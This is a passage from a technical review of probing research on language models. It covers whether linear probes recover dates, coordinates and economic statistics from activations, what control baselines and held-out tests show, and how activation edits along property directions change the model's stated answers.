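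| Firm's price-to-book ratio | 0.28 | 0.39 |

On common statistics, the model's written answers were as accurate as the probe or slightly more so, and for many large counties the model gave the exact population. The probe's advantage grew as the written answers got worse. For businesses per head, the written answers were almost unrelated to the true values, but the probe still ordered the counties fairly well.

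The probe's advantage over asking the model held for models from 1 to 70 billion parameters. It was largest for the small models, but the probe's rank correlation was still 0.16 higher on average for the 8B and 70B models. Price-to-book ratio is one of the exceptions, where the probe did no better than asking.

With only 25 labelled counties or firms, the probe already beat the written answers on most variables, by 0.05 on average. The probe has 4,096 weights, but it can learn from so few examples because a ridge weight vector is always a weighted sum of the training activations. Twenty-five examples therefore confine it to at most 25 directions, and the penalty shrinks it least along those with the most variation. The result suggests that the main differences between counties' vectors are closely related to differences in their economies.

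A probe trained on data at one geographic level can also make estimates at another. Buckmann and colleagues fitted probes to US states, where they had only 51 labels, and applied them to counties. They did the same for Germany and the EU. These probes beat the written answers on most variables, but did worse than random guessing for population. Buckmann and colleagues also added 25 principal components of the activations to a standard method for estimating missing values in tables, which reduced the error for US counties by 14% on average.

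### Why a probe can beat the model's own answer

Buckmann and colleagues explain this by proposing that the model has general knowledge of a place that it can't state as a number. The share of overdue mortgages in Orange County may never have appeared in its training data, but its vector for the county could still reflect incomes, house prices and the local economy. They add that training models not to make up facts may have left them less likely or less able to guess.

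The model gave a number almost every time with the unfinished-sentence prompt, so outright refusal can't be the reason. But it might still have given safe numbers. For every quantity except population, its written answers clustered on a few distinct values, while the probe's predictions didn't, and a model can't rank counties if it gives many of them the same figure.

Some of the gap may therefore come from reducing a spread of possible answers to a single one. If a model gives 60% probability to 3 and 40% to 4 for one county, and 90% to 3 and 10% to 4 for another, it would most likely write 3 both times, although its averages are 3.4 and 3.1. *Pretty Linear Liars* avoids this problem when measuring answers about birth years by averaging over the model's probabilities for the next digit. Comparing Buckmann and colleagues' probes with averages of this kind would show how much of the gap comes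 from having the model write a single number.

Buckmann and colleagues found no consistent improvement from step-by-step reasoning, which should help if a model has the relevant knowledge but needs to combine it. They compared Qwen 2.5 32B with QwQ-32B, a version of it trained to reason at length before answering, which used a median of 1,767 tokens per answer instead of 8. QwQ-32B did much better on the three county statistics where Qwen 2.5 was worst, but a probe on Qwen 2.5 beat both models' answers on most variables.

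The probe may instead learn something from its labels that is not in the model. The activation might indicate only that a county is poor and rural, while the probe learns from the labels how those traits relate to overdue mortgages. In that case, the paper's subtitle, "LLMs know more than they say", would be only half right.

Buckmann and colleagues tested this by removing the labels for the target variable. They first trained a small neural network on all the other variables in a dataset, then applied it to the one left out. It usually did worse than the language model's written answers. Training on the same variable elsewhere, such as using unemployment in the UK and Europe to predict unemployment in the US, didn't work well either. So a probe can't learn a general "high number" direction on one statistic and reliably reuse it on another, and labels for the target matter.

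They then added the target variable back in, using the model's own written answers as if they were true. The network now beat those answers almost every time, by 0.072 on average. This can happen because errors unrelated to the activation tend to average out. If the model writes 1%, 3%, 1% and 3% for four counties with similar vectors and a true rate of 2%, a smooth fit will predict about 2% for each. A consistent mistake, such as overstating the rate in every poor county, would not average out.

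This is good but not conclusive evidence that the probe can improve on the model without true values of the target. As the paper defines the training set, the network was still trained on true values of the other variables for the same counties on which it was later tested. It could have learned from these labels that a county's income is low and used that to estimate its mortgage arrears. Training on the written answers alone, with no true values, would be a cleaner test.

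*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) makes a similar claim about numbers that appear in the prompt. It fits ridge probes to the activations at the last token of each numeral, with the base-2 logarithm of the numeral's value as the target, so an error of 1 means being off by a factor of two. Buckmann and colleagues also took logarithms of skewed quantities such as population, so that a few huge counties wouldn't dominate the fit. Because the numbers here are in the prompt, a gap between what the probe reads from the activations and what the model answers couldn't come from missing facts about the world. Such a gap would favour an explanation based on how models produce numbers.

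### Representations that curve

A linear probe can recover dates perfectly even if their representations lie along a curve. Let $t$ run from −1 for a song released in 1950 to 1 for one released in 2020, with 1985 at 0, and suppose that the part of the activation that represents the date is $(t, t^2)$, which traces a parabola. The weights (1, 0) recover $t$ exactly, giving an R² of 1. The weights (0, 1) recover $t^2$, which is lowest in the middle and highest at both ends, so a threshold on it can pick out songs from the 1980s. This would be impossible if the dates lay along a straight line, because any weighted sum would then only rise, only fall or stay constant over time. The curve therefore lets later layers select a period in the middle of the range with one dot product and a threshold.

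The Manifold Probe, which Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, introduced in May, tries to recover such curves. (A manifold here is a curve or a surface that may bend through several dimensions.) It assumes that an activation is the sum of a part that depends only on the date $z$ and a part for everything else, and writes the date's part as

$$\phi(z) = u_1 f_1(z) + u_2 f_2(z) + \dots + u_d f_d(z)$$

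Each $f_k$ is a function of the date and each $u_k$ is a vector in activation space. In the example above, the functions are $t$ and $t^2$ (up to centring and scaling), and the vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1).

An ordinary probe has a fixed target, the year. The Manifold Probe chooses the target as well, by looking for the function of the date that a weighted sum can predict best. For activations $x_i$ and dates $z_i$, it minimises

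$$\sum_i \left(f(z_i) - w^T x_i - b\right)^2 + \lambda_w \|w\|^2 + \lambda_f \int f''(z)^2\, dz$$

The second term is the ridge penalty. The third penalises sharp bends in $f$ so that it can't overfit to individual songs. Setting everything to zero would give a perfect but useless fit, so $f$ must have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the training data. After finding one function, the method finds the next best one that is uncorrelated with it.

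One way to compute the solution is to alternate between two steps. The first holds $f$ fixed and finds the weights by ridge regression. The second holds the weights fixed, fits a smooth curve to the probe's outputs, and rescales that curve to get the new $f$. Modell proves that repeating these steps converges to the best solution under mild conditions. Regressing the activations on each $f_k$ separately then gives a vector $u_k$ proportional to $A^T f_k$, where $f_k$ is written as the vector of its values at the training dates. If $f_k$ is the year, $u_k$ points along the first PLS direction.

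Modell applied the method to layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, using 29,503 songs, films and books and 17,381 US places from Gurnee and Tegmark's datasets, with half of each held out for testing. For release dates, the best function was very close to the year itself at every layer, so the ordinary probe had been reading the most predictable function. The activations also predicted other functions of the date. Modell rotated the first five functions to be as close to zero as possible over most of the range, and the resulting functions roughly separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. Their test R² values were between 0.34 and 0.44, so the separation is far from exact. For places, the best function was more predictable than either latitude or longitude, and many of the rotated functions picked out individual US states.

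The method assumes that the date is independent of everything else about the work, but for real songs it isn't. Hip-hop hardly existed before the late 1970s, so a direction for hip-hop would look like a function of the date, and the fitted curve could include it. The problem would be worse for historical figures, since knowing that someone was a film star or a Roman consul narrows down when they died. Modell also notes that the method needs many examples relative to the size of the activations, perhaps tens of thousands for the largest models, unless the activations are first reduced with PCA.

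*Localizing and Evaluating Multinomial Concepts with Affine Subspaces*, a 2026 conference paper, describes concepts with many values more loosely, as flat subspaces that need not pass through zero. Such a plane could contain the whole parabola in the example. It would show which dimensions the date takes up, but not the order of the songs along the curve, which the Manifold Probe estimates.

### Evidence from newer models

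Both Modell and *Pretty Linear Liars* returned to Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, to study dates. Buckmann and colleagues studied economic statistics instead, in somewhat later models from the Llama 3, Phi-3 and Qwen 2.5 families. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) found in five models that an affine map (a matrix and a constant) could predict the output vector for an attribute's first token from the subject's activation. The signal was weak at the embedding layer and much stronger in the middle and late layers. This fits the pattern for dates in Llama 2, although these attributes were not quantities.

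The R² values for death years therefore come from models well behind the current best. The values rose steadily from 7B to 70B, which gives some reason to expect higher values in today's models. Outsiders can't check this for the leading commercial models because, as Buckmann and colleagues point out, the companies don't give access to the activations.

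## What quantity probes learn, and where they fail on new groups

Gurnee and Tegmark noted that their latitude probe could do well even if Llama 2 represented only which country each place is in. If the model has a separate direction for each country, the probe could learn a weight of 46 for France's direction and 0 for Kenya's. It would then predict 46° north for every place in France and the equator for every place in Kenya.

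A probe that only identifies a name's group, such as a place's country, could score very well. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, calculated that knowing the country alone gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude on Gurnee and Tegmark's data, which is better than any of their probes. Knowing only the century of someone's death gives an R² of almost exactly 1. Deaths spread evenly over a century have a standard deviation of 29 years, compared with about 450 years for the whole dataset, so differences within centuries barely affect the score. A high R² on randomly chosen test names therefore can't show whether a model has a timeline or just a set of centuries.

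### Leaving out a country or a century

To distinguish between the two explanations, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes without any examples from one group, then tested them on that group. If the model has only a separate direction for each country, a probe trained without French places cannot learn the weight for France's direction.

They scored these tests by proximity error. An entity's proximity error is the fraction of all predictions that are closer to its true value than its own prediction is. In the toy probe example, the predicted death years were 1730 for Newton, 1945 for Einstein and 1913 for Curie. Curie died in 1934, so her own prediction is 21 years off, while Einstein's is 11 years from her true date. One of the three predictions is closer than hers, so her proximity error is 1/3. Newton and Einstein both score 0. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average.

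The table shows the results for Llama 2 70B, averaged over groups. It also includes a test in which Gurnee and Tegmark left out a whole kind of entity, such as books or natural landmarks, from training. Each cell gives the error with the group included in training, then with it left out.

| Dataset | Group left out | Error for groups | Error for kinds of entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | Country | 0.071 / 0.164 | 0.113 / 0.147 |
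| US places | State | 0.121 / 0.188 | 0.173 / 0.203 |
| New York City places | Borough | 0.262 / 0.433 | 0.266 / 0.322 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 / 0.119 | 0.149 / 0.149 |
| Songs, films and books | Decade | 0.105 / 0.122 | 0.159 / 0.271 |
| Headlines | Year | 0.182 / 0.200 | 0.144 / 0.219 |

Leaving a country out of the training data more than doubles the probe's error, though the error stays far below 0.5. Leaving out a century hardly changes it. For example, a probe trained without people who died in the eighteenth century places them about as well as one trained with them, so the model can't have just one unrelated direction per century.

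Gurnee and Tegmark's probes placed held-out countries in roughly the right direction from the centre of the training data but at the wrong distance. They took this as weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates and that the probe memorises how to convert them into degrees. Broader membership features could produce the same pattern, and Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that a hierarchy of such features could explain their results. If the model has directions for "Romance-speaking" and "Western Europe", a probe can learn their weights from Spain and Italy and then place France fairly accurately. For dates, a direction for people associated with the Enlightenment would link the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries.

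The tests with held-out kinds of entity check whether the model has one latitude direction for cities and an unrelated one for lakes. The probes mostly worked on the held-out kinds, with songs, films and books as the main exception. For these, the predicted dates were still in roughly the right order, and Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that the probe dated a whole kind too early or too late. The rise for headlines, from 0.144 to 0.219, is also large, though they count that result as a success.

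### What static word vectors can already predict

Barenholtz tested how much of this a probe could read from static word vectors, which involve no language model. He used GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText. He represented each name by the average of its word vectors, such as those for "Isaac" and "Newton", and fitted the same kind of ridge probe on the same training names. These probes gave an R² of 0.42 to 0.57 for death year and 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates. His probes on Llama 2 7B gave 0.78 and 0.87, close to the published figures.

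Names carry this much information because static vectors reflect which words appear near each other in text. Barenholtz found that the vectors of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while those of western places were closer to the names of American universities such as Purdue. The vectors of southern places were closer to words such as "dengue" and "mozambican". Each association is weak, but a weighted sum can combine many of them to estimate a coordinate.

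An average of word vectors doesn't distinguish Isaac Newton from another Isaac or from Newton, Massachusetts. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate static vector for each Wikipedia article. It trains each article's vector to predict the words around links to that article and the other articles connected to it by links. The table covers only the 89% of places and 63% of historical figures that have such a vector.

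| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², death year | Median error, death year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average over name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average over name | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
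| Llama 2 7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

For death years, the article vectors' R² is within 0.02 of Llama 2 7B's, a difference that could easily be chance. So a high R² for death years is not evidence of anything beyond word associations. But R² gives a lot of weight to a few huge errors, and Llama's median error is clearly lower, at 84 years against 109 for the article vectors. Pythia's median error is 124 years, which is worse than the article vectors'. For places, Pythia ties with the article vectors on R², but its median error is half theirs.

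The article vectors also have an advantage because each is already assigned to a specific entity, while a language model has to work out which Newton is meant from the name. They were also fitted to Wikipedia, and the datasets were built from Wikipedia and related databases. Barenholtz therefore presents them as an existence proof that fixed associations can be enough once someone has identified the entity, not as a fair competitor to the language model. The people and places that have these vectors are also easier for every method. Llama 2 7B's R² falls from 0.82 to 0.68 on figures without one.

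Comparing the two kinds of static vector shows how much identifying the entity matters. With the same training text, replacing an average over the name with a vector for the article raises R² for death year from 0.65 to 0.80. Identifying the entity may also explain much of a language model's advantage over averaged word vectors. Averaging Llama's own embedding-table rows over a name's tokens gave only 0.52, about as good as the static word vectors, so the rest of the improvement has to come from the layers and not from merely combining the pieces of the name.

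### Order within a century

Barenholtz then tested how well probes order people who died in the same century. He subtracted each century's mean from the predictions and from the true years, and computed the correlation $r$ between the two sets of residuals. A probe that captures only the century scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. On the main test set, no representation scored above 0.12. If the values are roughly normal, a probe with a correlation of 0.12 would put two people who died in the same century, such as Newton and Bach, in the right order about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

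Barenholtz argues that a timeline should support this ordering, and that the language models' advantage lies mostly in sorting people into the right century. However, a real timeline with large errors would also order people badly within a century. Let $w$ be the share of the total variance that lies within groups. Suppose that the probe's predictions equal $R^2$ times the true value plus noise that has nothing to do with the group. (The factor $R^2$ appears because a fitted probe pulls uncertain predictions towards the mean.) With the total variance set to 1, the noise has variance $R^2(1-R^2)$, and the correlation within groups comes out as

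$$r = \sqrt{\frac{R^2 w}{R^2 w + 1 - R^2}}$$

Barenholtz's figures give a $w$ of 0.004 for death years within centuries and 0.04 for latitudes within countries. The table compares the correlations this formula predicts with the ones he measured.

| Representation | Death year within centuries, predicted / measured | Latitude within countries, predicted / measured |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.19 / 0.06 |
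| Pythia 2.8B | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.34 / 0.20 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.12 / 0.12 | 0.48 / 0.35 |

For death years, the measured correlations are what one would expect from a noisy timeline, so they aren't evidence against one. But century labels with mistakes near the boundaries could also produce weak correlations. For latitudes, every representation orders places within countries worse than a noisy map would, so the predictions probably depend partly on country membership. This fits Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that leaving countries out of training hurts probes much more than leaving out centuries. The formula is only a rough guide because it assumes errors are the same size everywhere, and Llama's errors are much larger for ancient people.

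The activations do contain information about position within a country. Barenholtz removed everything a linear map could predict from the country label, which brought the probe's overall R² down to 0.01 or less. A new probe trained on what was left of Llama's activations still ordered places within countries, with a correlation of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The original probe's correlations were lower, at 0.35 and 0.23, probably because the much larger differences between countries dominated its fit. One direction per country can't explain this result, since a single set of weights has to distinguish north from south within many countries at once.

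When he also removed what the static word vectors could predict, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39, so those vectors can't linearly predict most of Llama's ordering within countries. Within centuries, the same step reduced the correlation from 0.13 to 0.03.

### Leaving out continents and long periods

Barenholtz also held out larger groups than Gurnee and Tegmark had. He divided the historical figures into five blocks with roughly equal numbers of people and trained a probe on four blocks at a time. The table gives the median error in years for each held-out block, and the last row gives the median error under ordinary random splits.

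| Deaths left out of training | GloVe | Pythia 2.8B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 935 BC to AD 1150 | 644 | 538 | 509 |
| 1151 to 1385 | 174 | 191 | 133 |
| 1386 to 1599 | 156 | 137 | 108 |
| 1600 to 1814 | 183 | 133 | 97 |
| 1815 to 2021 | 398 | 328 | 337 |
| None (random split) | 174 | 139 | 101 |

A Llama probe trained without any deaths from 1600 to 1814, the block that includes Newton, is typically off by 97 years for people in that block, close to its usual error. This shows that the probe can place people in roughly the right part of the timeline, but not that it can order them within the block. If the deaths were evenly spread, guessing 1707 for everyone in the block would give a smaller median error, about 54 years.

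The large errors come from the blocks at either end, which have training data on only one side. They lower the R² over all five blocks to 0.19 for Llama 2 7B, 0.11 for Pythia, −0.11 for GloVe, −0.16 for Word2Vec and −0.27 for the article vectors. The baseline for these scores is below the usual 0, because a probe that always guessed the mean of its training data would guess too late for the early blocks and too early for the late ones. With five equal blocks, its R² would be −0.56 times the share of variance between blocks, or perhaps −0.5 here. So even the probes on static vectors carry over slightly to unseen periods, and the Llama probe carries over better. The article vectors nearly matched Llama on random splits but fall well behind on unseen periods. This is the best evidence in Barenholtz's data that the language model encodes something about dates that the static vectors lack.

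No such advantage appears for places. With each continent held out in turn, R² was negative for every representation. For Llama, it was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. With the Americas held out, Llama's median error in longitude was 152 degrees, enough to move Chicago east to about the longitude of Afghanistan. The probe probably predicts something close to the average longitude of the other continents. If the model marks places as being in the Americas along some direction, that direction hardly varies in the remaining data, so ridge regression would give it little or no weight.

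These results look much worse than those from 2023, even though both papers tested Llama 2 7B. When Gurnee and Tegmark left out a century, proximity error on that model rose only from 0.129 to 0.133. One reason for the difference is the size of the groups left out. A missing century usually has data on both sides, while Barenholtz's earliest block covers two thousand years and has data on only one. Similarly, leaving out a whole continent removes most of a country's neighbours, which remain in the data when only that country is left out.

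The other reason is the metric. Proximity error is the fraction of other predictions that are closer to the true date, so an error of the same number of years raises it less in periods with few people. In a period with 350 people per decade, being 64 years off gives a proximity error of about 0.12, assuming predictions are spread like the true dates. Before 1150, the dataset averages only about 33 people per decade, and being 300 years off gives about 0.05. R² uses the squared error in years, so ancient figures dominate the later score even though they hardly affect the 2023 one.

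### Control tasks

John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to check whether a probe could succeed without the structure the researcher is looking for. In a control task, the researcher keeps the activations and the probe the same but replaces the labels with arbitrary ones. If the probe does nearly as well on these, its score on the real labels is weak evidence about the model.

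The simplest control would give every historical figure a random death year. No probe can predict random years for new names, so the test score would be near zero whether or not the model has a timeline. This rules out memorised names as an explanation for a good test score, but it doesn't rule out century labels.

A better control would assign the same arbitrary year to everyone in a century. If the model only has a separate indicator for each century, a probe with weights (1750, 1850, 1950) predicts the real midpoints, and one with weights (1850, 1950, 1750) predicts the scrambled years just as well. If the activation held a single number that rose steadily with time, no linear probe could fit the scrambled years, because its predictions would have to rise and then fall. The gap between the real and scrambled scores would measure how much the model contributes to the order of the centuries.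 A probe could still fit both if the activation held enough other information about each century, so a small gap would be inconclusive.

### Untrained networks and the share of an activation

An untrained network is another useful control, because any information in its activations comes from the input and not from learning. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, argue that a linear probe can succeed even on random features if there are enough of them. Imagine computing a thousand random wavy functions of a quantity. None of them is a straight line, but a suitable weighted sum can come very close to one. For $k$ quantities, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ some probe has a mean squared error of at most $\epsilon$ once the number of random features $d$ satisfies

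$$d \ge \frac{k K^2 C^2}{\epsilon \delta}$$

where $K$ bounds the size of the features and $C$ measures how complicated the quantities are as functions of the input. Halving the permitted error doubles the number of features that guarantees it. In their simulation with two quantities, about 100 random features were enough for an R² near 1.

The paper's experiments all use vision models, where the quantities, such as an object's position, are visible in the image. Newton's death year, by contrast, isn't contained in the letters of his name, and similar spellings don't imply similar dates. A probe on an untrained language model could perhaps estimate the period from the style of the name, but the model has no information about Newton. So the theorem is a weaker objection to probes for facts about entities than to probes for things present in the input. For entities, static word vectors are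 a stricter control than an untrained model, because they are trained on text.

Kutluozen and colleagues also reverse the probe, predicting the activation from the quantity and measuring how much of the activation's variance the quantity explains. Suppose an activation has 100 numbers with equal variance, one of them the date and the other 99 unrelated to it. An ordinary probe, which predicts the date from the activation, gets an R² of 1, but the reversed one gets 0.01. In a second test, they check whether the directions with the most variance are the ones that track the quantities. In a third, they train a probe under one condition and apply it under another.

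They applied these tests to DINOv3, an image model from Meta, using drawings of people and animals whose positions they controlled. The ordinary probe had an R² of 0.91 on the trained model and 0.66 on an untrained copy. The reversed probe had 0.19 and 0.02, a much larger relative gap. When they changed the style of the drawings, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained model and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained one. Training clearly made a difference, but the positions explained only about a third of the most variance that any twelve quantities could have explained.

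A low score on the reversed probe doesn't mean the representation is poor. Newton's activation has to help predict text about optics, Cambridge and alchemy, so his death year should account for only a small part of it. As a rough guide, Barenholtz found that removing everything predictable from the century of death took away less than 4% of the variance in the language models' activations for historical figures, but almost all of the probe's accuracy. The reversed probe can also give misleading comparisons. On 3D Shapes, a set of simple computer-generated images, untrained DINOv3 scored 0.67 and the trained model 0.11, although ordinary probes were equally accurate on both. The untrained network's activations varied along only a few directions, and those mostly followed the simple properties of the images.

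### Combinations the probe has not seen

Leaving a combination of attributes out of the training data is a milder test than leaving out a whole group. For example, a probe might be trained on eighteenth-century physicists, eighteenth-century composers and twentieth-century physicists, then tested on dating a twentieth-century composer. The training data includes both the century and the profession, but not together.

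If the two attributes simply add, an exact linear probe will get this right. Let $z$ be the activation for each combination. Adding means that the step from physicist to composer is the same vector in both centuries, so

$$z_{\text{20th, composer}} = z_{\text{20th, physicist}} + z_{\text{18th, composer}} - z_{\text{18th, physicist}}$$

If the step from physicist to composer in the model's representations is the same in both centuries, a linear probe that gives 1950 for the twentieth-century physicist and 1750 for both eighteenth-century people must give 1950 + 1750 − 1750 = 1950 for the twentieth-century composer. If the step depends on the century, the probe may give the composer a different year.

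A probe that sorts people by century can misclassify a new group even when the attributes add. If Newton is at (0, 0), Einstein at (1, 0) and Bach at (−2, 1), then Stravinsky, a composer who died in 1971, will be at (−1, 1). A common type of classifier draws the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. Here that boundary is halfway between Newton and Einstein, where the first number is 0.5. Stravinsky's first number is −1, so the classifier wrongly puts him in the eighteenth century. It fails because the step from physicist to composer, (−2, 1), has a large component opposite to the step between centuries, (1, 0). If Bach were at (0, 1), the two steps would be at right angles, Stravinsky would be at (1, 1), and the same boundary would classify him correctly.

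In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) prove a general version of this for attributes with two values. They consider classifiers fitted by gradient descent on logistic loss, and require the fitted classifier to be right on every combination and to give the same probabilities whichever permitted training set it saw. Under these conditions, each representation must be a sum of one vector per attribute, and the changes produced by switching different attributes must be at right angles. The converse also holds. Ten attributes give 1,024 combinations, but eleven examples can be enough if ten of them each differ from the eleventh in a single attribute.

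Requiring identical probabilities is strict, and real models only partly meet the conditions. Uselis and colleagues tested image models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families. Sums of one vector per attribute value explained about 40% to 60% of the relevant variance, compared with 12% to 42% in a random baseline. Steps for different attributes had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, so they were nearly perpendicular. Models whose representations were closer to these sums also did better on unseen combinations, though this may be partly because stronger models do better on both measures.

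Even in untrained vision models, probes can work as well on unseen combinations of properties as on ordinary test data. Kutluozen and colleagues trained probes on three sets of images, leaving out half of all combinations of two properties. On the combinations left out, probes on trained DINOv3 had R² values of 0.42, 0.95 and 0.85, nearly the same as on ordinary test data, but probes on an untrained copy showed no drop either. Success on such a test therefore shows that a probe will work on new combinations, but not that the model learned to represent the properties.

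The additive picture also helps explain Gurnee and Tegmark's results for songs, films and books. Suppose that being a film adds a fixed vector to an activation, and that a date probe was trained without films. The probe may map this vector to a nonzero value, say −15 years. Every film would then be dated 15 years too early, but the films would still be in the right order, which matches the pattern Gurnee and Tegmark report. The theory's guarantee doesn't cover a continent left out of training, because it requires every value of the predicted attribute to appear somewhere in the training data, and the missing continent contains values that don't.

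For language models, there is a way to measure how similar two probes are that closely tracks how well one will carry over to the other's data. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, compare the weights $u$ of a probe trained on one dataset with the weights $v$ of a probe trained on the new data, whose covariance matrix is $\Sigma$:

$$\frac{u^T \Sigma v}{\sqrt{u^T \Sigma u}\,\sqrt{v^T \Sigma v}}$$

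Ordinary cosine similarity leaves out $\Sigma$ and treats all directions alike. For example, the weights (1, 0) and (1, 3) have an ordinary cosine similarity of 0.32. If the two numbers in the new data are uncorrelated, with variances of 1 and 0.01, the adjusted similarity is 0.96, because the large second weight hardly affects the predictions.

Ying and colleagues tested this on 24 datasets of yes-or-no properties, including whether statements were true, using Llama and Qwen models. They measured performance by the chance that the probe ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. In every setting, the adjusted similarity accounted for at least 93% of the variation in this score, while ordinary cosine similarity accounted for between 6% and 72%. This strong relationship is partly expected, because the adjusted similarity equals the correlation between the two probes' outputs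 on the new data. Calculating it also requires labels for that data to train the second probe, and anyone with those labels can test the first probe directly.

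## Changing the quantity inside the model and watching its answer

Even a very accurate probe can pick up information that the model doesn't use. Heinzerling and Inui point out that if every name produces a different activation, one could work out from the activation anything one could work out from the name. Successful decoding therefore shows only that the information is easy to extract. Finding out whether the model relies on it requires an intervention.

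### How the edit works

Suppose a researcher has a direction $u$ for birth year, fitted on other people, and asks the model "In what year was Isaac Newton born?" While the model processes the name, the researcher replaces Newton's activation $h$ with

$$h' = h + \alpha u$$

and lets the remaining layers run as usual. The model states a year, and the researcher repeats the process with other values of $\alpha$. If the stated year gets later as $\alpha$ rises and earlier as it falls, the direction affects the answer.

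How the answer changes depends on how later layers read the activation. In a simple case, they take a weighted sum with weights $r$ and turn it into a year with some function $g$, so the edited answer is

$$g(r \cdot h + \alpha\, r \cdot u)$$

If $r \cdot u$ is zero, the edit does nothing, as in the earlier toy example. If $r \cdot u$ is positive and $g$ always rises, a stronger push gives a later year. But equal increases in the push add equal numbers of years only if $g$ is also a straight line.

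Heinzerling and Inui ran this experiment on six properties, using PLS components as the directions. For each property, they edited the model's representations of 100 entities not used to fit the directions, each at 80 strengths. The strengths cover the training entities' range of positions along the direction. Each edit starts from the entity's existing position, so a strong edit can move an entity already near one end beyond the range of the training data.

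A later layer can partly undo a change made in an earlier one, so they edited five neighbouring layers, centred 30% of the way through the model. They made the edits at the last token of the name, up to two tokens before it, and one token after it. In a preliminary search on Llama 2 7B, edits at the final layer had no effect, presumably because no later layer was left to carry the change to the end of the prompt.

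The table shows some of Llama 2 13B's answers. The philosopher Karl Popper was born in 1902, and Zittau is a small German town. The strengths are rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

| Edit strength | Popper's birth year, component 1 | Popper's birth year, component 5 | Zittau's population, component 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1880 | 12,000 |
| −0.5 | 1619 | 1882 | 20,000 |
| −0.1 | 1887 | 1882 | 40,000 |
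| 0 | 1902 | 1902 | 40,000 |
| 0.1 | 1902 | 1902 | 10 million |
| 0.2 | 1902 | 1929 | 1.3 billion |
| 0.5 | 1932 | 1964 | 7.5 billion |
| 1.0 | 1941 | 2012 | 7.5 billion |

The answers mostly move in the right direction, but they stay the same for several steps and then jump. With component 1, a medium push towards earlier years gives 1619, but the strongest push gives 1815. The model's answer for the population of Zittau reaches that of China and then that of the whole world. Heinzerling and Inui suspect that the model tends to give numbers that are common in its training text, and that the way numerals split into tokens also affects the answers.

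Each entity's score is the rank correlation between edit strength and stated value. For Popper, component 1 scores 0.91 despite the out-of-order answer of 1619, and component 5 scores 0.98. The next table gives the mean scores for Llama 2 13B, alongside the R² for PLS predictions of the model's unedited answers.

| Property | R² of the PLS prediction | Mean rank correlation of edits |
|---|---|---|
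| Birth year | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Death year | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Latitude | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Longitude | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Population | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Elevation | 0.43 | 0.88 |

Elevation was by far the hardest property to predict, but edits changed the model's answers about it most reliably. Longitude was easy to predict but responded worst to edits. Heinzerling and Inui take the low edit scores for longitude and population to mean that the model encodes these properties less well, but the R² values don't support that. The two columns can rank properties differently because a few badly predicted mountain towns can greatly lower R² for elevation, while an edit scores well as long as it keeps raising the answer.

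Longitude also wraps around at 180 degrees, so a place pushed far enough east should end up in the west. This probably explains little of the low score, because few places are near that line. Strong pushes may have made the answers meaningless, since the plotted changes in longitude, including their spread, reach thousands of degrees.

### What "monotonic" means here

Heinzerling and Inui call a representation monotonic if it keeps entities in the right order along one direction. For entities $i$ and $j$ with activations $x_i$ and $x_j$, where $i$ has the larger value of the property, they require

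$$x_i - x_j = \alpha_{ij} u, \qquad \alpha_{ij} > 0$$

If a third entity $h$ has a larger value still, then $\alpha_{hj}$ must be greater than $\alpha_{ij}$.

This makes sense only for the part of the activation that encodes the birth year. If it applied to the whole activation, everyone's activations would lie on a single line, and Newton's would differ from Einstein's only because they were born in different years.

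The definition constrains the order of the entities but not the distances between them. If people born in 1700, 1800 and 1900 sit at positions 0, 1 and 5 along $u$, the scale is monotonic, but a push of 1 moves the first person's birth year forward by a century and the second's by only about 25 years, assuming the years are evenly spaced between those positions. On a calibrated scale, $\alpha_{ij}$ would be proportional to the difference in years, with positions such as 0, 1 and 2, and the same push would add a century to either birth year.

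The editing experiment tests the definition only indirectly. It changes one person's activations and checks the order of the model's answers, so it doesn't establish how the activations of real people are arranged. It is good evidence that the directions can influence the answers in roughly the intended order, but it doesn't show that anyone can choose in advance a strength that will shift the model's answer about Newton by exactly fifty years.

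### Side effects on other quantities

Heinzerling and Inui then pushed along the direction for one property while asking about another. In Llama 2 13B, pushing along the birth-year direction also moved the stated death year. Their figure's caption gives a rank correlation of 0.68 for this effect, but the printed matrix shows 0.66, with 0.68 for the reverse edit. The birth-year edits moved the stated year a person started work as consistently as the birth year itself (0.84 for both). They also affected the stated elevations (0.42) and populations (0.36) of places. The population direction moved stated birth years (0.76) more consistently than it moved stated populations (0.65).

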